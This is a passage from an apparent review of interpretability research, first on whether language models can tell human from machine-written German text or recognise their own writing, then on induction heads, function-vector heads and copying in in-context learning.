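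This can only be part of the explanation. A narrow cloud of points can lie in the middle of a wide one, and then no straight boundary separates them. For a linear probe to work, the averages of the two classes must also differ, and compression doesn't explain why they would.

The probe directions from different subsets are very similar within a benchmark and moderately similar across benchmarks. Quaremba and colleagues see this as a sign of a shared direction for machine text, but they caution that it may not be universal. The transfer scores in the table also stay within one benchmark. None of the 16 detectors is a simple word counter, so the comparison lacks the kind of baseline Garg recommends.

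### Three German corpora

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, included such a floor and also asked the models for their own judgment. The study used three collections of German texts in which machine texts match human ones in topic:

- 300 chat messages, cut to 25 words, of which students wrote 61 and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the rest
- 103 segments from 14 local newspaper articles and their machine-written counterparts
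- 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half from the textbooks and half from ChatGPT

The students never published their messages, so no model can have memorised them. Laubrock split the data by group, keeping together all texts that derive from the same human original.

The models were six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Laubrock gave each one a text, asked in German whether a human had written it or an AI had generated it, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

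$$e = \log p(\text{"AI"}) - \log p(\text{"human"})$$

To cancel out any preference for the option named first, Laubrock asked each question with both orders of the options and averaged the results.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A judge can fail because it can't tell the two kinds of text apart, or because it can but leans heavily towards one answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, measures these separately. Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well the evidence $e$ separates the classes. Response bias, written $c$, measures the tendency towards one answer:

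$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the share of machine texts that the judge labels "AI", $F$ is the share of human texts that it labels "AI", and $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means chance performance, 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and 2 to an AUC of 0.92. A positive $c$ means that the judge tends to answer "human".

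Suppose two judges each read three human texts and three machine texts, and answer "AI" whenever $e$ is above 0:

| | $e$ for human texts | $e$ for machine texts | Texts called "AI" | AUC | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | −6, −5, −3 | −4, −2, −1 | 0 of 6 | 8/9 | 1.73 |
| Judge A, plus 4.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 4 of 6 | 8/9 | 1.73 |
| Judge B | −4, −2, −1 | −6, −5, −3 | 0 of 6 | 1/9 | −1.73 |

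Both judges call every text human. Judge A is only biased, since adding 4.5 to all its scores makes five of its six answers correct. No such correction can give Judge B a positive $d'$, because adding the same amount to every score never changes which of two texts scores higher. A $d'$ reliably below zero therefore can't come from bias alone. Something about the machine texts must make the judge more likely to call them human.

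In a pilot study, Laubrock tested four commercial models on the chat messages and found both kinds of failure. With each of five prompts, every model labeled at most 16 percent of the machine-written messages "AI". Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ordered 69 to 90 percent of pairs correctly, depending on the prompt, so its failure was mostly a bias against answering "AI". GPT-5.4-mini's ratings ordered only 20 to 34 percent of pairs correctly.

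### Good probes and poor answers

The table shows $d'$ for the probes, for a classifier that uses only counts of words and word pairs, and for the models' own answers before and after post-training. Laubrock fitted probes at every layer and reports results from two thirds of the way through the network. Here $d'$ can be at most 3.14 for the newspaper segments and 3.73 for the textbook summaries.

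| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Word counts | 1.73 | AUC of 0.99 or more | AUC of 0.99 or more |
| Gemma 3 4B, answers | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B, answers | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B, answers | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B, answers | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
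| Apertus 1.5 8B, answers | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B, answers | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

The word counter does at least as well as the typical probe, so the probes are not evidence that the models compute anything about authorship beyond the wording. The other baselines support this: counts of letter sequences, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, and the average of the text's token vectors before the first layer. On the chat messages, a probe on that average reached 1.48, slightly above the median for probes on deep layers.

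A linear classifier can use information inside the models to distinguish human-written from model-written texts, but the models' answers mostly don't reflect that information or vary with it in the wrong direction. These $d'$ values describe the probabilities behind the answers. The answers themselves often didn't vary at all, and in 23 of the 36 combinations of model and corpus, the model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts.

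The clues that separate human from machine writing differ between kinds of text. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on the newspaper segments to the chat messages, it tended to rank human messages as more machine-like than model-written ones, with a median $d'$ of −0.46 for the Gemma models. A model that relies on the same signs of machine writing everywhere can therefore judge news correctly and chats wrongly. Its errors on chats need not mean that it has a general authorship signal and reports the opposite. The result also gives reason to doubt that Quaremba and colleagues' transfer scores would hold for a shift as large as the one from news to private messages.

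Most post-trained models were more likely to label a chat message as AI-written if it had long words, adjectives, nouns or difficult sentences. In this corpus, however, the students used more long words and adjectives, while the machine-written messages contained more verbs and adverbs. Laubrock suspects that the models' answers reflect an outdated stereotype, though the data don't test this. Earlier assistants wrote formally and much text on the internet describes them that way, but current models can imitate a group chat.

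### The effect of post-training

Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average across the six model families, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.56. For a model that starts at chance, a drop of this size lowers the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50 to about 40 percent. The average drop was similar over three wordings of the prompt, at 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and corpus showed a decrease with every wording.

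For three of the base models, the developers also released versions from intermediate stages of post-training. Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, this stage lowered $d'$ from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus, and later stages changed it little.

Laubrock tried to correct the models by putting labelled examples in the prompt. Sixteen examples helped in most cases, so part of the problem is that the models don't reliably match features to the right label. But base models and post-trained models improved about equally, and the post-trained model remained worse in all five comparisons.

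Post-training also changed how the models use explicit information about the mix of texts. When the share of AI texts stated in the prompt rises from 20 to 80 percent, the prior odds rise by a factor of 16, from 1 : 4 to 4 : 1, so an ideal judge would raise $e$ by $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ for every text. The base models raised it by 6 to 51 percent of that amount. Five of the six post-trained models raised it by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, partly because they give more extreme probabilities in general.

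### Joining layers and swapping activations

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same architecture and start from the same weights, so one can combine them. In model stitching, the lower layers come from one version and the upper layers from the other. Activation swapping is more selective, since one can limit it to chosen tokens in one layer. Laubrock used both methods to find out where supervised fine-tuning changes the judgment of the textbook summaries:

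| | Apertus, $d'$ | OLMo 2, $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower layers from base, rest fine-tuned | 0.59 (8 layers) | −0.01 (16 layers) |
| Lower layers fine-tuned, rest from base | −0.50 (8 layers) | −0.48 (6 layers) |
| Fine-tuned model with base activations after the text | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Base model with fine-tuned activations after the text | −0.42 | −0.61 |

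Both models have 32 layers, and the lower layers decide the result. Restoring the base model's early layers brings judgment back to the base model's level, while using the fine-tuned model's early layers is enough to make it worse. Fine-tuning therefore changed more than the way a finished judgment turns into a word, because in that case the upper layers would decide the result.

The last two rows show the effect of swapping activations at layer 16, at the tokens of the question and answer cue that follow the text. This swap carries over the whole difference between the two versions, while swapping the activations of the text itself at the same layer has almost no effect. So by the middle of the network, the two versions' representations of the text are interchangeable for this judgment, and the versions differ in the information from the text that is held at the later tokens.

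Probe results support this account. A probe trained on the base model works almost as well on the post-trained model when it reads the tokens of the text. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the same transfer lowers $d'$ by 0.7 to 1.9 points in the upper third of the network. This comparison is less informative for the longer texts, because probe scores on them are often already at their maximum.

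Swapping the text's activations in the lower layers of Apertus carried over between 22 and 64 percent of the difference, while in OLMo 2 it carried over nothing at any layer. A stitched model can also behave unlike either of the models it was made from. Placing a single fine-tuned layer below the base layers of Apertus raised $d'$ to 0.73, better than both original versions. Stitching therefore shows which weights are sufficient to produce the change, but the layers above may still do the relevant computing.

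### Why negation improved

Post-training doesn't always harm such judgments. Laubrock repeated the experiment with public lists of true and false statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly in all six base models, but several of these models answered poorly. Supervised fine-tuning raised the $d'$ of the answers from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to the maximum of 4.54 in Apertus.

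The word "not" seems to have had no effect in the base models. A probe trained on simple statements like "The city of Bokaro is in India" ranked false negated statements above true ones, with a $d'$ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. It apparently detected whether the city and the country belong together. After fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way ranked the negated statements correctly in both models.

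As with authorship, the difference between the two versions had reached the tokens after the statement by the middle of the network. But in OLMo 2, much of the difference first appeared in the statement itself. Swapping only the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82 percent of the improvement, even when the question came after the statement, so fine-tuning must have changed how OLMo 2 encodes negation in general.

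The fine-tuning data may explain the opposite results. A keyword search of OLMo 2's data found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, and none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Fine-tuning may improve a judgment when the data contain valid examples of it, and otherwise change it as a side effect. The search can't establish this, so Laubrock tested the effect of such examples directly.

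### Two thousand labelled examples

Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model several times on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs also included 1,994 questions about whether a person or an AI had written a German news article, with either correct or random answers.

| $d'$ of the answers | No added questions | Random answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
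| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning on about 2,000 correct labels turned a useless judge into a good one, even for newspaper segments and textbook summaries from other generating models. The same training made the model worse than chance on the chat messages. A probe within the fine-tuned model could still separate the chats with a $d'$ of 1.32, so the model still contained the information.

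The model had probably learned to apply the signs of machine-written news to everything. To check this text by text, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the original base model and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. Classifiers that use only word or letter counts from the same news articles reached 0.32 and 0.43.

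The probe still predicted the model's answers well after Laubrock accounted for word counts, while the counts added little once the probe's scores were known. This is the best evidence in the study that a model's judgment of authorship uses more than word counts. The fine-tuned model seems to have connected its answer to features that the base model already represented.

The experiment doesn't show why ordinary post-training harms these judgments. The run without added questions didn't reproduce the drop, but it used only 2 percent of the official conversations and updated only a small add-on to the weights. It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models.

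### Recognising its own writing

Asking a model whether it wrote a text is a different task from asking whether an AI wrote it. In Laubrock's pilot study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the machine messages, yet neither called more than 14 percent of its own messages "AI". In other experiments, researchers ask models directly whether they wrote a text, and post-training helps with that task.

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small chat model, one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. The chat model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a matching human text in 52 to 66 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset, and did better than chance on three of the four datasets. The base model stayed at chance on all four.

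Length confounded a second test, in which the model had to choose which of two texts it had written. It initially seemed able to tell its own texts from those of other AI models, but its texts were often longer. When Ackerman and Panickssery cut all texts to equal length, the model lost most of this ability but could still tell its own texts from human ones. It may therefore recognise the typical style of a chatbot rather than its own style.

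To find a direction behind the model's answers, the researchers selected 290 pairs of texts that it had judged correctly. They averaged the model's activations just before the answer, then subtracted the average for human texts from the average for the model's own texts. They also removed the component that distinguishes answers such as "yes" and "no" or "I" and "he". Adding the resulting vector around layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim almost any text as its own, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing almost any text. The vector had little effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task.

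Two more tests show that the vector does more than force an answer. When the researchers removed this direction at layer 16, the model claimed authorship in fewer than 30 percent of cases instead of about 50 percent. They also added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not at the answer position. This also changed whether the model claimed the text and which of two texts it chose as its own.

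In the base model, too, the direction responds more strongly to the chat model's texts. But the strength of the response correlates with the answer only in the chat model, and only weakly, at a little over 0.1. So the base model represents a relevant difference that it doesn't use. That difference may be fairly superficial, because the texts that produce the strongest response are cheerful and conversational, and those that produce the weakest are unpleasant or technical.

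A linear classifier can use a model's activations to distinguish human text from model text much better than the model's own answers do. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B summarise BBC articles in one or two sentences and compared its summaries with human ones. Their classifier used the average activation over each summary, without the article or the prompt, and reached an AUC of 0.99. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text on average, reached only 0.48.

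In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment on a similar set of BBC summaries, the answers put 61 percent of pairs in the right order. The models and prompts differ slightly, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Ardoin and colleagues call this ability self-recognition, although the classifier only had to separate the model's summaries from human ones. They don't report the minimum number of words the classifier needs, and Laubrock's results suggest it could be high.

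Asking other models directly has given mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models could identify their own outputs to some degree, and another in which they instead chose the answer they considered best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that some models claim to have written a large share of texts, regardless of who wrote them, while others almost never claim any. These response biases can hide any ability a model has to tell its own texts from others. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) attributes the failures with single texts to models recognizing their own writing internally but not using this in their answers, and improved the answers by editing the models' internal representations.

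### The Assistant's voice

Larger models can be much better at this task. In G. (2026), *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence summaries, and almost zero that it had written human ones. But it gave similarly high probabilities for summaries by its base model. It also gave low probabilities for many texts it had written in character. The probability was 0.05 for summaries it had written as a pirate, though it was 0.89 for those it had written as a librarian.

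The model therefore seems to recognise the voice of the Assistant, the character that post-training teaches it to play. When the prompt told it to play the character that had written the text, it claimed the text as its own with an average probability of 0.78. So the question "Did you write this?" is about style and role as much as about which program produced the words.

Model outputs also contain a more specific sign of self-recognition, which doesn't require asking. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities as a model reads a text:

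$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is low when a model assigns most of the probability to a few possible next tokens. Five chat models from different developers each processed answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. A general chatbot style can't explain this, because all the answers came from chatbots. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also essentially absent in the OLMo-3 32B base model. It appeared with supervised fine-tuning, at first only when the text was in the assistant's turn.

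A model becomes more confident as it reads its own text, which contains few surprising tokens. This seems to be partly because the model represents how surprising the latest token was. Steering Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct towards low surprise lowered the entropy of its predictions, and steering it towards high surprise raised the entropy.

However, the model uses something else when it reports whether it wrote a text. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, but they wrote the first words of its answer themselves ("Haggis is"). They did the same with other topics. They then asked the model whether someone else had written the start of its answer, and it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.56 to 0.99, depending on the topic.

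They then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, so the model must compare the answer with the original request when it forms its verdict. The part of the change along the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, and the remaining part reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore react to its own text through one mechanism and report on it through another, so a wrong report doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the text.

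## The attention heads behind copying and in-context learning

When a probe predicts a text's author or date from the model's activations at the last token, it relies on information that attention heads have moved there from earlier tokens. The best understood of these heads are induction heads, which copy repeated text. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed that induction heads account for most of what large models learn from their prompts. Later experiments support this for copying, but much less for abstract tasks such as naming a country's capital.

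### The induction circuit

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B. If the text is repeating itself, the next token is C. Barez and colleagues use this sequence to explain how two attention heads in different layers can predict C:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of C now also holds the information that the token before it was B.
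2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second B computes a query that matches a key meaning "the token before this one was B". Only the position of C has such a key.
3. The induction head adds the value from that position to the residual stream at the second B, which makes C more likely as the next token.

A single layer can't do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the two positions that need to match have no information in common before the first step.

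The circuit works for any tokens, including sequences that the model has never seen, so researchers look for induction heads by showing a model $s$ random tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the share of its attention that the head, at the $i$-th token of the second copy, gives to the token that came next in the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1. In the eight small models that *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined, the best head scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. The score only measures where a head attends, and a head with a high score need not promote the token it attends to.

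### Two meanings of in-context learning

The term "in-context learning" has two meanings, and much of the disagreement about induction heads comes from confusing them.

In the first, it means that prediction gets easier as a text goes on. If $L_t$ is a model's average loss at the $t$-th token, the usual measure is

$$L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, recommend calling this the token-loss difference, to distinguish it from the second meaning of in-context learning, few-shot learning. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains a few examples of a task and the model has to solve a new case. For example, after "Peru: Lima, Kenya: Nairobi, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". This task is abstractive because the answer doesn't appear in the prompt. An extractive task, such as picking the first word from a list, has an answer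 that appears in the prompt.

One can describe both as inferring a hidden property of the document, such as its author or the rule behind its examples, but the two measures can give different results. Novels repeat character names and programs repeat function names, so a model that is good at copying will have a large token-loss difference even if it can't name any capitals.

### The 2022 hypothesis

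Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, the token-loss difference rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms), and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same short window. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the 500th token is about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times that for the 50th.

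Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. They meant a broader kind of copying, in which a head matches tokens that are merely similar to the current one and promotes something similar to what followed them.

Their best causal evidence comes from ablations in small models. In those without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost the entire token-loss difference. For models with MLPs, they considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* gives a reason for this caution. Removing the top induction head significantly hurt copying in three of its small models, but removing the MLP in the same layer often did as much damage or more.

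In another experiment, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. A head can then match on the previous token without help from another layer. As predicted, the sudden improvement now also occurred in one-layer models, and it came earlier in models with more layers. So induction seems to be enough to produce the improvement, but large models may also use other mechanisms.

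For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found that some heads that copied random sequences also performed more abstract tasks. When a text appeared in several languages, one head attended to the corresponding words. Another, given two-word lines that followed simple templates, put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines with the same template. At "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish". But the researchers did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, and their ablations of smaller models used the token-loss difference, so the results couldn't show what few-shot learning depends on.

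### Function-vector heads

Function-vector heads are the main alternative explanation for few-shot learning. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt first average a head's output over many prompts for one task $t$, such as naming capitals. Call this average $\bar a_t$. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Peru may go with Nairobi, and replace the head's output with $\bar a_t$. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

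$$S(a) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\; a := \bar a_t) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Since $\bar a_t$ is an average over many countries, it can't contain the answer for Egypt in particular. If it makes "Cairo" more likely, it must carry information about the task.

Adding up the average outputs of the best heads gives a function vector, which can make a model do the task without any examples. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B with a rule in which the third item of a triple repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1 percent of the time. The function vector raised this to 86 percent, while a random vector of the same length gave 0.5 percent. Other heads still have to turn the rule into an answer. With the function vector in place, disabling nine later heads that retrieve the item reduced accuracy to 13 percent.

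Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to find function-vector heads and 19 others to test the effect of removing heads, with ten examples in each prompt. No head ranked in the top 2 percent on both scores in seven of the models, and the overlap was 5 to 15 percent in the other five. The scores are still related, since a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

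This overlap affects ablation results. When the researchers removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier studies had found. But when they spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

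For the token-loss difference, removing induction heads instead had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' ablations and the few-shot results can therefore both be right.

The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by where they attend in random sequences. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but does not eliminate it.

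Ablating a whole group of heads can also hide what its members do. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied Pythia models on tasks where they had to infer a rule about pairs of numbers and answer A or B. Among the heads that responded to the examples, some supported the correct answer and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one of the six settings, the effects on the log odds of the correct answer were:

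| Heads removed | Average change in log odds |
|---|---|
| Supporting heads | −0.25 |
| Suppressing heads | +0.29 |
| Both | 0.00 |

Removing these heads only as a group would have made them appear to do nothing. In larger models, removing induction heads has a small effect, which could in principle also be because their individual effects cancel out.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

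Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

One explanation is that induction helps some heads learn a better mechanism, which then replaces it. But this doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention has become more varied. In that case, function-vector heads with little induction should matter less, but removing them seriously hurt performance.

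Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. Induction heads may have contributed to this early rise, or both may have depended on something else the model was learning at the time. Only an intervention during training can distinguish between these possibilities.

### Copying tokens and copying words

A head that copies one token at a time can't easily explain translation, since a word may be three tokens in one language and two in another. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads that copy whole words or names. A tokenizer might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head at the position just before the word makes "ax" more likely two positions ahead, it probably carries information about the whole word.

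They placed a word after a sequence of random tokens, repeated the sequence, and stopped after the word's first token. They then replaced the first copy with unrelated tokens, so there was nothing left to copy, and restored the output of a single head from the original run. The head's concept-copying score is the average increase in the probability of the word's second token, $c_2$:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[\,p(c_2 \mid \text{head restored}) - p(c_2 \mid \text{nothing restored})\,\right]$$

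The set $C$ contained 1,024 names and other terms. The token-copying score used random tokens in place of a word and measured the probability of the very next token. Both scores measure a head's effect on the output, so comparing them is fairer than comparing an effect with an attention pattern.

The heads that ranked highest on the two scores were mostly different. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, and concept heads to the end of the next word, where models tend to store information about the word as a whole. Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head from Llama-2-7b and had the model continue lists of words:

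| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Mostly unaffected | Clearly worse |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it has two ways to copy them. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results.

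Without its top 32 token heads, out of 1,024 heads, Llama-2-7b tended to paraphrase sentences it should have copied, changing "in many cases" to "many times" and moving phrases around. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain injury. One patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

In translation, concept heads carry the meaning of the word, while function-vector heads carry the instruction for what to do with it. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that translates the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". They then moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian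 one, and the model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian.

These groups of heads overlap somewhat. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also has the highest function-vector score, and some heads copy both tokens and words. Olsson and colleagues' translation head may have been one of these. It had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens but scored only 0.20 for promoting the token it attended to, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally.

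### Training without a reward for copying

All these ablations concern fully trained models. A model might need induction heads to develop abstract abilities even if it can later do without them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing what a model learns from.

They first tried to suppress the induction heads directly, without success. When they penalised the heads' attention pattern, the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of each head as it formed, the model formed three times as many. So they removed the incentive to copy.

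In their method, called Hapax, the model reads ordinary text, but some tokens don't count towards the loss. A position $j$ is left out if its token and the one before it already occurred together earlier in the context:

$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \quad \text{for some } i < j$$

In the sequence A B C A B C, the rule excludes the second B and the second C but keeps the second A, because an induction head couldn't have predicted it. The rule excluded 31.7 percent of the 41.7 billion training tokens. Şahin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model with this rule and compared it with an ordinary model that had the same architecture and training data.

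The method greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued 93.7 percent of repeated random sequences and the Hapax model 13.3 percent. A control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random reached 93.5 percent, so the loss of training signal alone can't explain the difference. By the end of training, the Hapax model had recovered somewhat, but its accuracy was still 66 percent below the ordinary model's. It was also worse at almost every extractive task.

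The researchers tested 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt and got a different result. In some tasks, the right answer often appears among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that excluded examples with that answer. The counts in the table include only tasks with a statistically significant difference between the models.

| Model size and test | Ordinary model, accuracy (%) | Hapax, accuracy (%) | Hapax better |
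|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, standard | 20.6 | 19.5 | 13 of 22 tasks |
| 1 billion, answer not in examples | 15.1 | 22.1 | 26 of 28 tasks |
| 2.8 billion, standard | 23.0 | 25.2 | 19 of 27 tasks |
| 2.8 billion, answer not in examples | 18.4 | 30.3 | 29 of 29 tasks |

The second version exaggerates Hapax's advantage. In a task with few possible answers, leaving the right one out of the examples makes them misleading. The smaller ordinary model's accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 64.6 to 2.7 percent, far below chance, presumably because it chose from the labels it had seen. Hapax did better when the right label was missing (36.8 percent) than when it could appear (17.4 percent), which suggests it had learned to avoid repeating answers.

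Tasks whose answers rarely repeat are a fairer test, and Hapax did well on them too. The smaller model formed the past tense correctly 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 55.3 percent for the ordinary model. These figures were the same in both versions of the test. For capitals, Hapax scored 42.3 percent and the ordinary model about 30. Both models translated poorly, averaging 6.1 and 4.3 percent. The two models acquired their abstract abilities at about the same point in training.

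Under Hapax, however, the sudden rise in the token-loss difference disappeared, and the measure got worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed it using only tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump either, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to reflect mainly the model learning to copy, which helps it predict about a third of all tokens.

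Hapax didn't eliminate induction heads. One of its 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Of the ten heads with the highest scores, six made the repeated token less likely. Some prefix matching may not need training. When the researchers inserted previous-token information from a partly trained model into a network with random weights, the highest prefix-matching score among the network's heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

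A stricter version of Hapax also excluded near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It cut copying by 89 percent, but average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9 percent. Translation still improved, to 7.9 percent. This version excluded more than half of all tokens, and the random control doesn't cover such a large loss of training signal, so it is unclear whether average accuracy fell because of reduced copying or reduced training.

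### What abstract learning needs from copying

Models need induction heads to copy arbitrary sequences and to do some tasks that require more than copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic sequences whose structure they could learn only from the prompt. Without induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion became much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. These results are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, because a model already stores a word's past tense or a country's capital in its weights and needs the examples only to identify the task.

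It is also fairly well established that models with one to seven billion parameters can do such abstract tasks without most of their induction heads, and that these abilities can develop when copying is much weaker than usual. None of the experiments shows that the abilities would develop without any copying, and none involved removing heads from a model as large as those companies now deploy.

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens: a standard model with 3 billion parameters, one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one that runs the same block of layers twice. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in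 the standard one. Most strong induction heads in the grown model descended from heads that already did induction when the network was shallow. Function-vector heads remained important in all three models.

The previous-token heads may matter more than the induction heads they supply. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, removing two of them brought accuracy on in-context tasks close to zero, while the Hapax models were less sensitive. This doesn't mean that abstract tasks depend on copying, because previous-token heads also help a model assemble words from fragments. But a study that removes only induction heads leaves the previous-token heads, a shared part of the circuit, intact.

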